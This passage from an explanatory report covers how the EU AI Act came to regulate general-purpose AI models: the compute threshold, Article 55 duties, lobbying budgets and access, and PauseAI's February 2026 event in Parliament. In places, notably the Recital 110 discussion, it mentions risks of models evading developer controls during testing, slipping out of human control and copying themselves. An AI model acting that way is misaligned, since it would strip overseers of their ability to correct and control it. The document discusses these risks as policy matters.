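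In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", or informal document without official status. They located the risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They rejected a two-tier approach and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would have to publish a model card, a short description of a model's abilities, limits and test results. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the breaches.

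Mistral, a Paris start-up, had led a push to exempt foundation models altogether, according to a TechCrunch report republished by AIPressRoom. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, also put pressure on governments. Ministers in both countries were open about their industrial motives. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, argued that the country could compete in the "top AI league" only if lawmakers regulated the uses of the technology rather than the technology itself, The Decoder reported.

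The three governments had a reasonable point about many everyday harms. The same language model is nearly harmless in a cooking app and dangerous in a system that decides on asylum claims, and the company that deploys it knows which use it is building. But their argument does not work for flaws that the model brings into every application, because the deploying company can rarely repair them. It is even weaker for dangers that do not depend on the application, such as a model that helps an attacker make a weapon or evades its developer's controls during testing. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that a law without foundation models would be a historic failure.

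Spain now needed a text that the ambassadors would accept. On the same day, it proposed what it called "only very limited obligations" in a second note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same title as October's. Spain replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and "very capable" with "systemic risk", and dropped the outside testers and auditors. A model would fall into the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

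Eight days later, during the decisive trilogue, negotiators were working from the leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The threshold was now ten times lower, at 10^25. Several smaller changes also made the rules stricter:

| Point | Presidency draft, 28 November | Compromise text, 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, counted cumulatively |
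| Deliberate attacks on the model to find weaknesses | No specific duty | Developers must carry them out and document them |
| Risks that developers must assess | Those from sale and use | Those from development, sale and use |
| When developers must notify the Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Also within two weeks of learning that they will reach it |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

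The last row mattered to Parliament, which can veto only delegated acts. The presidency had told the ambassadors that it would probably have to concede some delegated acts to Parliament. The December text narrowed one duty, however. The November draft would have made the developers of all general-purpose models evaluate them by standard methods, but the December text required this only in the upper tier.

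France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of legal duties. The negotiators kept the duties but let developers use codes of practice to show that they comply. According to a Euractiv report quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), the negotiators also exempted free and open-source models from most of the rules, unless the models posed systemic risk. The exemption was valuable to companies that published their models, such as Mistral.

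After the deal, France still objected that the threshold was too low and the duty to summarise training data too broad, but it gave in when the ambassadors unanimously approved the text. Parliament's two lead committees endorsed the law by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The plenary adopted it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council's ministers then approved it unanimously. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024.

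### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The law defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market. The negotiators' December text required both that a model reach many users and that it have foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In the final definition, the market effect can come from either the model's reach or those negative effects, so a model with few users can now pose systemic risk if it could, say, help someone release a pathogen. The harm must still be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model.

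Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it considers criteria such as the model's number of parameters and how many business users it has. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold is the same in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

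Anyone can check roughly where a model stands with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, which gives the factor of six.

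Suppose a developer trains two models on 15 trillion tokens each, one with 70 billion parameters and the other with 400 billion. Two models in Meta's Llama 3 family of 2024 are about these sizes.

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

Only the larger model exceeds the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses it at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. Spain's November proposal of 10^26 would have left the larger model below the threshold too, and a model trained on the same data would have needed more than about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross it. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore decided whether some of the largest models of 2024 had extra duties.

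The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training one at that level cost tens of millions of euros. Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, while tests of dangerous abilities need a finished or partly trained model. But compute measures the effort put into training, not the model's abilities. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. As hardware becomes cheaper, more models cross the threshold, including some no longer among the most advanced.

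The negotiators knew this, since Spain had warned in October that the proxy came from recent research on language models alone. The law partly compensates by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and letting developers contest the classification of models above it. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Until then the threshold stays fixed, although the definition it approximates changes with the world's best models.

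### The duties in Article 55 and the recital on control

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, which also makes a dangerous model harder to steal.

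These duties do not name the risks that providers should look for, but the negotiators put examples in a recital. The examples in the European Commission's *Recital 110* include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. They also include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model does something its developers did not want and may be unable to stop. Another is the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. Eight years after Delvaux's draft, EU lawmakers had put a concern about losing control of AI into a binding act, although a recital creates no duties by itself.

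Most of this list was already in the compromise text of 6 December. In that text, a neighbouring recital on summaries of training data is marked "proposed by EP", but the one on systemic risk has no such note. The phrase about control and human intent comes from the declaration that governments, including China's, had signed at Bletchley Park a month earlier. Much of the rest follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published on 30 October. The recital attributes the list to "international approaches". This suggests that the drafters borrowed language that governments had already agreed to, and that the Council would therefore have found hard to oppose.

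A recital is not legally binding, but officials and judges use it to interpret the articles. A provider would therefore struggle to justify assessing systemic risk without considering loss of control, and the 2025 Code of Practice made this risk more explicit. The largest disaster this recital describes is a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The recital's list of examples is open-ended, so it does not exclude worse cases, but the drafters did not mention human extinction.

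### Requests that did not become law

People who had asked the EU to cover general-purpose models got much of what they wanted. The Act gives developers of these models their own duties, and the most powerful models must be tested before release. It does not include the pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for. The Act does not let the Commission stop a company from training a more capable model, and developers need no licence or prior approval to begin. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that training will pass the threshold, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

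The negotiations also weakened the requirements for independent testing. Spain's October plan would have required outside testers vetted by the AI Office. Under the final text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and may use internal or external testers as appropriate, so a company can do much of the testing itself. The final law also dropped Parliament's demand for corrigible models. Article 55 requires developers to reduce the risk that people lose control of a model, but no article requires that people always be able to correct it.

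The Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which resembles the suspension that Spain had proposed as a last resort. But that power concerns the EU market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Providers that sell in the EU must still assess risks that arise during development. A company that trains a model in California, uses it only for its own research and never offers it in the EU appears to have no duties under Article 55, however much compute it uses.

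## Who lobbies MEPs about advanced AI, and with what means?

The companies and campaigners who fought over the AI Act's rules for powerful models kept lobbying after the law passed. Some want to prevent an AI catastrophe, some defend digital rights and consumers, and some sell AI or represent companies that do. All of them care how strictly the AI Office enforces the law and whether the EU rewrites it.

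### What each camp wants

During the AI Act negotiations, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, argued that developers of general-purpose models should share responsibility for safety. Two other safety groups ask for more. PauseAI, co-founded by the Dutch activist Joep Meindertsma, campaigns for a pause in AI development. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ControlAI wants governments to formally recognise superintelligence as such a threat. MEPs cannot easily act on either demand, because the AI Act does not provide for a pause and security policy lies outside Parliament's legislative powers.

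The Future Society, a non-profit with its head office in Boston, works more closely on the legal text. Its entry in the EU's lobby register, which LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces, lists the AI Act, the since-withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also work mainly on technical proposals.

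In November 2026 The Future Society and two similar groups, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the EU's heads of government. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the Commission to use all its powers over the most capable models, including evaluating them, fining their providers and removing them from the market. They also want officials to check providers' claims about their computing power and test results. Most of these requests are to apply a law that Parliament has already passed. The groups also ask the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed.

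European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, also wants strict enforcement, but of other parts of the Act. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes work on the Commission's guidelines for prohibited uses of AI, on facial recognition at Pride marches in Hungary and on a full ban on biometric mass surveillance. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, and BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's consumer organisations, are regular allies. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, is closer to the safety groups than most of this camp. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues against making AGI the sole focus, because "highly capable models already demand urgent governance".

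Most of the large companies want lighter rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens parts of the AI Act and of data protection law. Meta replied in a lobbying paper that the package "falls significantly short" and asked for a "complete overhaul of Europe's digital rulebook", according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) by LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules. In 2026 Mistral, which had opposed the Act's rules for foundation models, presented a 22-point plan in Brussels for speeding up AI development in Europe. Anthropic's lobbying in Washington, by contrast, has concentrated on AI safety and tighter regulation, according to *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026).

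### Money and staff

The EU Transparency Register is a public list of organisations that lobby Parliament, the Council or the Commission. Companies on it declare how much they spend each year on lobbying the EU. The table compares the biggest technology spenders with three non-profits. Groups not shown in the table may still be registered.

| Organisation | Amount | What the amount covers | Staff and funding |
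|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Over €10 million | Annual EU lobbying, register at 11 May 2026 | Company funds |
| Amazon | €9 million | Same | Company funds |
| Apple | €8 million | Same | Company funds |
| Microsoft | €7 million | Same | Company funds |
| Qualcomm | €4.5 million | Same | Company funds |
| EDRi | €670,410 | Advocacy on all subjects, 2025 | 19 full-time staff and one part-time; foundations give 72 per cent of income, companies 17 per cent |
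| Future of Life Institute | €446,619 | EU advocacy, 2024 | Six lobbyists, equal to 3.25 full-time posts; almost wholly one foundation (2025) |
| The Future Society | €1.99 million | Entire budget, 2023 | Four lobbyists, equal to two full-time posts; foundations and other donors |

The company figures come from LobbyControl and keep rising. In October 2025, Euronews was still reporting €7 million for Apple. The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The 23 companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each account for €73 million of that total, and hundreds of smaller budgets make up the rest. The industry employs the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, of whom 437 hold badges that let them into Parliament's buildings.

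Meta's budget is therefore at least 22 times what the Future of Life Institute spends on EU advocacy. The gap may be smaller on AI alone, because Meta also lobbies on data protection and social media, while the institute's work in Brussels is mostly about AI. Organisations do not have to declare how much of their budget they spend on each subject.

The institute discloses its figure voluntarily and explains, in a register statement reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026), that the €446,619 includes salaries and payments to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. It could afford to spend far more. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the institute's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, lists about €38.5 million in donations received in 2025. All but about €30,000 came from the Lightcone Foundation, which attached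 no conditions. The €38.5 million is roughly what Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft together declare for lobbying the EU, but the institute works worldwide, and its EU spending a year earlier was little more than 1 per cent of that amount.

The Future Society has several donors. In 2023 the largest were DALHAP Investments, which gave €750,000, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave €377,000. The Future of Life Institute gave €365,000, about 18 per cent of The Future Society's budget, so the two groups are not entirely separate voices when they make the same argument to an MEP.

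EDRi's income of €2.47 million in 2025 was spread much more widely among donors. Sixteen foundations contributed, including Ford, MacArthur and the Open Society Foundations, and none gave as much as 10 per cent of the total. The largest single sum, €250,000, came from Vodafone Germany. EDRi states on its website that its fundraising policy limits corporate donations to 30 per cent of its yearly budget. Digital-rights campaigners therefore also depend mainly on philanthropy and take some money from technology companies, but losing any single donor would not force them to close.

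### What the public records miss

The register is a poor basis for comparing companies with non-profits. Since September 2021, organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have had to state their total budget and main contributors, but not their lobbying budget. The €1.99 million listed in the table for The Future Society is therefore its total budget, which also paid for work outside Brussels. Transparency International's EU office, which runs the database Integrity Watch EU, calls comparisons between the two categories "factually misleading" and wants the same reporting duties for everyone.

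The company figures are also unreliable. The register is not legally binding, and it has too few staff to check most entries. LobbyControl suspects that many companies declare too little. In 2025, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, filed a complaint about implausible entries. Registrants then changed or withdrew declarations worth €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of this came from increases, and the rest came from overstated amounts or withdrawn entries. The proven errors therefore mostly made lobbying look bigger than it was. Many companies may still declare too little, since hidden spending is harder to detect than a mistake such as entering a company's whole turnover.

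Declared figures also depend heavily on what an organisation counts as lobbying. In Germany, the Future of Life Institute names three people who may lobby on its behalf and describes occasional events and meetings with members of the Bundestag, but for the same year it declares spending of €0 and no full-time posts.

Declared meetings are a second source of evidence. Since November 2023 Parliament's rules have required every MEP to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists about parliamentary business. Before then the duty applied only to rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs. An entry normally gives a date, a name and a subject. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) cites 232 declared meetings between large technology companies and MEPs in the first half of 2025, or about nine a week. The records leave out draft amendments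 that lobbyists e-mail to MEPs and conversations at receptions, because these are not scheduled meetings.

In January 2025 the Commission extended its disclosure of lobby meetings from about 400 top officials to around 1,500 and began to publish minutes, Euronews reported. LobbyFacts, a database run by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, combines the register with records of the Commission's high-level meetings, but not of MEPs' meetings. It lists seven meetings for The Future Society, though the true number is probably six, because two entries have the same date, official and subject. To find out how often the group met MEPs, readers have to look through the members' own declarations.

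### How lobbyists reach MEPs

A lobbyist's most direct method is to give an MEP something ready to use, such as a draft amendment or a parliamentary question. EDRi helped draft questions on digital trade and data transfers that MEPs put to the Commission. Its staff also presented their position on prohibited AI to the working group of MEPs that monitors the AI Act, and met regularly with MEPs who had negotiated the law "to jointly strategise on its protection". EDRi also sits on the steering group of the Democratic Tech Alliance, a cross-party group of MEPs.

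Companies use these methods too, and can also hire people politicians already know. When Mistral opened its Brussels office in 2023, it put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) adds that President Emmanuel Macron was known to listen to him. This connection mattered because France had a vote on the AI Act in the Council, as well as MEPs in Parliament.

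Open letters cost little and can attract press coverage, but their signatories may have ties to the organiser. In September 2024 Meta coordinated a letter titled "EU needs AI", which claimed to represent European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners. The signatories of the safety groups' letter of November 2026 included two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

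PauseAI prefers street protests. According to Pakhuis de Zwijger, an Amsterdam debating centre, its protests in Brussels and London drew coverage from Politico, TIME, Euronews and the BBC. Protests can make an issue visible to people who would never read a briefing, but they do not give a rapporteur wording to use in a bill. In February 2026 PauseAI also took its case inside Parliament. Campaigners similarly cite opinion polls to persuade politicians that a demand is popular, but an MEP can learn little about which clause voters would support from a poll on whether people fear superintelligence.

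The Future of Life Institute runs a website about the EU AI Act and sends out its EU AI Act Newsletter every two weeks. The issue of 24 November 2026 opens with routine news about who now chairs the Act's Advisory Forum, what the national representatives on the AI Board discussed, and how to comment by 15 January 2027 on a draft form for assessing effects on fundamental rights. None of this obviously advances the institute's cause, but it saves a parliamentary assistant several hours of reading, whatever the assistant's views on extinction risk.

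The choice of articles further down is less neutral. The newsletter summarises a Financial Times report on the EU's renewed push for global AI rules, the three safety groups' open letter, and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Uuk sets out the letter's demands without any objection to them, and does not mention in that item that his employer has funded The Future Society. He does state who publishes the newsletter and names the source of each item, so readers can check his summaries. The institute probably benefits because people in Brussels come to know it as a reliable source before it asks them for anything.

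More than 125 British parliamentarians back ControlAI's campaign on superintelligence, which is led by Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords. Ahmed also describes ControlAI as active in Germany, Canada and the United States but mentions no campaign among MEPs, so it is unclear whether the group has one. Two MEPs signed the November letter, but other organisations wrote it, and they were seeking enforcement of the AI Act rather than recognition of a security threat. ControlAI's work in Germany could still affect EU law if it persuaded the German government to take up the cause in the Council.

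### OpenAI's paper of September 2022

Lobbying papers seldom become public while a law is still being negotiated, but in June 2023 TIME published a seven-page document that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, also drew on Commission records that he had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like," one Commission source recalled, but the company gave more detail in its September paper.

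| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No such default; a shorter list of duties for foundation models |
| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work | Amendment absent |
| Exempt minor uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions that a person then selects | Exemption for systems with no material effect on human decisions |
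| Let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first | Perrigo reports no result |

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of EDRi told TIME of OpenAI. The text did match OpenAI's requests, but this does not prove that OpenAI caused it, since Microsoft, Google, the US government and ten software associations had made the same main argument. Perrigo also called the June text final, when it was only Parliament's negotiating position. The 2024 law did, however, keep at least that text's position on the high-risk default.

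In public, OpenAI sounded much keener on regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. He then toured world capitals calling for global rules. But in London he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days. OpenAI's spokesperson told TIME that European policymakers had asked for the 2022 paper, and that the company supported the separate category for foundation models.

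The two positions can be reconciled, since a company can believe that GPT-3 needs few rules and that some future system needs a licence. OpenAI also wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT. Still, it wanted strict oversight for systems that did not yet exist and lighter duties for the products it was selling. Daniel Leufer of Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused whenever anyone proposed to make them the legal minimum.

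In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, Reuters reported. This goes further than the 2022 paper, which presented the company's own precautions as a reason not to classify its systems as high-risk. In April, Rojas described OpenAI's effort to stop individual US states from passing AI laws. The call for national rules is compatible with that effort, because a single national law would replace state laws. The EU already has mandatory rules, so MEPs would learn more from OpenAI's position on particular duties, such as outside testing before release, than from its support for regulation in general.

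### Do safety groups have too much access?

Some journalists and campaigners worry more about the safety groups than about the companies. They are concerned about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. Many members have concluded that this means preventing human extinction. A Politico article, as summarised by NEWS.am, described the Future of Life Institute as a lobbying group backed by Elon Musk, with ties to a "controversial ideology popular among tech billionaires". It credited the institute with influence on some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act, and reported a worry that unlikely threats could distract from pressing ones.

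Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a comment piece for the news service MLex, directed the charge at officials rather than lobbyists. He wrote that many people in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that its focus on catastrophe "holds increasing sway" over an older tradition concerned with human rights.

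The Future Society states in the EU register that it represents only its own interests, and the Future of Life Institute says the same in Germany. These declarations rule out a client who pays for a particular amendment, but not the influence of a donor who chooses which groups to fund because of what those groups already believe, which is closer to what the critics mean. The institute's defenders could add that it can hardly have been a front for Google and Microsoft, since both companies argued against it and lost, according to the same Politico article.

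Meeting records give little support to the claim that AI safety groups have more access to MEPs than industry has. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 66 per cent of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests. The remaining third was split among safety groups, trade unions, universities, consumer bodies and everyone else. The count is incomplete because most of it predates the rule requiring all MEPs to declare meetings, but it covers the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs who wrote the text. The imbalance was larger at the Commission, where 86 per cent of senior officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. LobbyControl reports that the Commission held five workshops while preparing the Digital Omnibus, and that 114 of the 138 participants came from companies and nine from civil society.

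The charge is stronger if "outsized" means more access than a group's size would suggest. The Future Society, which had the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists, had two meetings with a Commission cabinet in the first half of 2024, or one per full-time post. The technology industry's 890 lobbyists had 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, or about one for every six lobbyists. The comparison is rough, since the years differ, the 146 meetings may cover only the largest firms, and two meetings are a very small sample. Still, a few specialists who knew the AI Act well could evidently get meetings. Three of The Future Society's meetings took place in October and November 2023, when negotiators were deciding how to handle foundation models.

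Bertuzzi's claim concerns whom the Commission hires, so it cannot be tested with data on meetings or budgets. The Transparency Register records lobbyists but does not record officials' earlier jobs or the ideas they bring. Testing the claim would require comparing the careers of the AI Office's staff with the priorities they set, and doing the same for officials who come from industry.

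## What happens when campaigners and scientists speak in Parliament?

Campaigners who want to reach several MEPs at once often try to speak in Parliament. A scientist who "addresses the European Parliament" may be giving evidence to a committee that is working on a bill, or speaking in a meeting room that a single MEP has booked. The two can look the same in a photograph, but MEPs can do much more with evidence given to a committee.

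### Hearings, workshops, hosted events and protests

| Occasion | Who convenes it | Who chooses the speakers | Record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | A committee, with the approval of Parliament's Bureau | The political groups' coordinators and the committee chair | Programme, speakers' contributions and usually a video | Evidence for the committee |
| Workshop | STOA or a policy department, a unit that advises committees | Parliament's staff, with the MEPs who lead the event | Programme and often a recording; not always open to the public | Advice |
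| Event hosted by an MEP | One or more MEPs or a political group, often with an outside organisation | The hosts and their partners | Whatever the organisers publish | The speakers' own views |
| Protest outside | Campaigners, with police permission | Campaigners | Press reports and the campaigners' own material | None in Parliament |

A committee may hold a hearing if it considers one essential to its work on a subject (Rule 222 of the rules of procedure, European Parliament, 2025). The Bureau, made up of Parliament's President and vice-presidents, must approve the hearing. A committee can also invite an outsider to speak at an ordinary meeting. Either way, the people who write amendments hear the speaker and can ask questions.

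On 14 July 2026, the consumer protection committee questioned Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. The month before, the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from some of Anthropic's models, so much of the discussion was about Europe's dependence on American AI. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, asked how Anthropic would keep Europeans safe and keep its model out of the wrong hands. Greenberg pointed to a programme through which some 150 organisations were finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. He also warned that competitors would probably have models with similar hacking abilities within months.

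Van Sparrentak told Politico that the hearing showed Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". Her committee could do little about the substitution because it cannot force a particular person from an invited company to attend. Parliament can punish companies that stay away by withdrawing their lobbyists' access badges, as it did with Amazon in 2024 after the company declined to discuss warehouse conditions with the employment committee. Safety campaigners would usually be glad to attend but need a committee to invite them.

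Workshops are less tied to current bills. On 29 April 2025 STOA held one on AI in science, chaired by the Spanish MEP Lina Gálvez. The programme, in the European Parliament's *Generative AI and scientific development* (2025), lists ten outside speakers: five from universities, two from the Commission, and one each from a publisher, a data industry association and a coalition for reforming research assessment. The topic closest to loss of control was the worry that scientists might depend on AI to summarise and even review each other's papers. STOA recorded the event but provided no interpretation from English, although Parliament works in 24 official languages.

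MEPs can host events without a committee vote. They can organise meetings themselves or through their political groups, in rooms that belong to the groups, according to the European Parliament's *Events organised by MEPs*. On 13 January 2026, Michał Kobosko of the liberal Renew group and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens hosted a lunch on publicly funded AI with four organisations, including the Mozilla Foundation and Open Future. The organisers used it to launch their policy brief, according to Open Future's *Public AI and Europe’s Digital Sovereignty* (2026). For a hosted event, an organisation normally finds a sympathetic MEP and presents its case to whoever accepts the invitation.

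Lobbyists who speak at such events or co-host them must be in the Transparency Register. The Bureau introduced this rule in June 2023, and it took effect on 12 July, according to Agence Europe's *Active participation of lobbyists in internal European Parliament events will be subject*. Similar conditions already applied to committee hearings, according to a draft of the decision (European Parliament, 2023). Registration lets MEPs identify speakers, but nobody checks the speakers' claims.

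### Why an event in the building is not Parliament's position

Parliament takes a position by voting, for example on a resolution or on its mandate for negotiating a law. Only its President represents the institution as a whole. An MEP who books a room for a speaker doesn't set Parliament's position or represent it, even if dozens of colleagues attend and all agree with the speaker.

Parliament has rules meant to prevent confusion on this point. It says that intergroups, in which MEPs from different parties meet to discuss a shared interest, may not use its name or logo. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, reports in *After outcry over Justice for Palestine concert headlined by antisemitic French rapper* that Parliament also barred outside groups from using the logo after the concert drew accusations of antisemitism. President Roberta Metsola said that Parliament had "neither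 organized nor endorsed" the event.

Parliament also lets in groups whose views few MEPs would defend. In February 2026 AllatRa, an organisation that critics accuse of spreading pro-Russian messages and conspiracy theories about aliens, held an event there on nanoplastics with the Czech MEP Ondřej Knotek. *EU Parliament hosted event by group accused of being pro-Russian sect* (Eccles, 2026) reported that other MEPs complained, but that the body responsible for administration found "no sufficient grounds" to investigate. Speaking in Parliament therefore does not make a person's claims more credible.

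The President can give an outside event a formal link to Parliament by granting it patronage. But patronage includes no funding or right to use Parliament's rooms, and the President can withdraw it at any time, according to the European Parliament.

### PauseAI's meeting of 23 February 2026

PauseAI held a conference in Parliament on the morning of Monday 23 February 2026, as part of PauseCon, a training weekend for its volunteers. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* says the group moved the weekend from December partly so that Stuart Russell could come. Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. The other speakers included Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who writes the EU AI Act Newsletter.

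PauseAI, which organised the event, published the fullest account of it, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. The article quotes four MEPs, so at least four of Parliament's 720 members took part, but it does not identify a host or give the number of MEPs present. In a version on its website titled *EU Parliamentarians Acknowledge the Risk of AI* (2026), PauseAI captioned a photograph "Stuart Russell addressing the European Parliament", which readers could easily take to mean a speech to the full Parliament.

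The meetings declared by Ondřej Kolář, one of the four, do not show who hosted the conference. *Ondřej KOLÁŘ* (2026), an unofficial copy on the website MP of the Week, lists 54 meetings up to June 2026, none of them with PauseAI. A conference may not count as a scheduled meeting under the disclosure rules, although Kolář has declared several panel discussions.

Russell made a similar case that week at a conference in Paris, according to an independent report, The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*. Speaking on 24 February, he described AI systems' behaviour in tests as "flashing warning signals" for policymakers. The article does not corroborate what the MEPs said in Brussels. PauseAI is unlikely to have invented remarks by named politicians, who could have objected publicly, but it had a strong incentive to choose the remarks most favourable to its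 cause.

Kolář, a Czech member of the EPP, came closest to PauseAI's position. He praised AI's uses in medicine and research, then warned, "If we don't regulate the pace of development something terrible might happen." Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said the wake-up call was coming from the companies' own chief executives and proposed developing a framework with them. She added that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium on AI development", without saying that she would vote for one. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's two rapporteurs, called loss of control a real threat and said, "We need to deal with the risk." Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Social Democrat, wanted a global approach and thought the EU could still influence how AI is governed. His position as a vice-president of Parliament does not make his remark an official statement.

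PauseAI does not report that any of them promised to table an amendment, draft a resolution or put a question to the Commission, though any MEP can put a question without a majority. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that when MEPs questioned the Commission about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, the Spanish EPP member Pablo Arias Echeverría asked what could be done to stop people using such models for political ends. A question like this gives officials something specific to answer, whereas agreeing with speakers at a friendly conference commits an MEP to very little.

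That afternoon about 100 people protested on the Place du Luxembourg, just outside Parliament, around a large black box that represented the opacity of advanced AI. Inside, according to PauseAI, Fournes had asked MEPs to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. The protesters went further and wanted the EU to start negotiating a treaty to pause all frontier AI "beyond the current state of the art", in the words of PauseAI's call to protest, until safety research had made progress. An MEP might accept the first demand but reject the second because it would also stop models far short of superintelligence. MEPs also could not have started those negotiations themselves, because the Council authorises treaty talks and the Commission usually conducts them.

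### Were the speakers' claims accurate?

Russell told the meeting that if companies succeed in building superintelligence, "most experts" put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 50 per cent. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. One bullet in six chambers gives a chance of about 17 per cent, which is within his range.

The figures are lower in the largest published survey. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent in two versions of the question and 10 per cent in a third, which mentioned people's inability to control AI. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. "Many experts"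 would therefore have been accurate, but "most" is true of one version at best, by a narrow margin.

Russell's claim was conditional, however, and the survey question was not. If superintelligence is the only way AI could cause extinction, the two are related as follows:

chance of extinction = chance that superintelligence is built × chance of extinction if it is built

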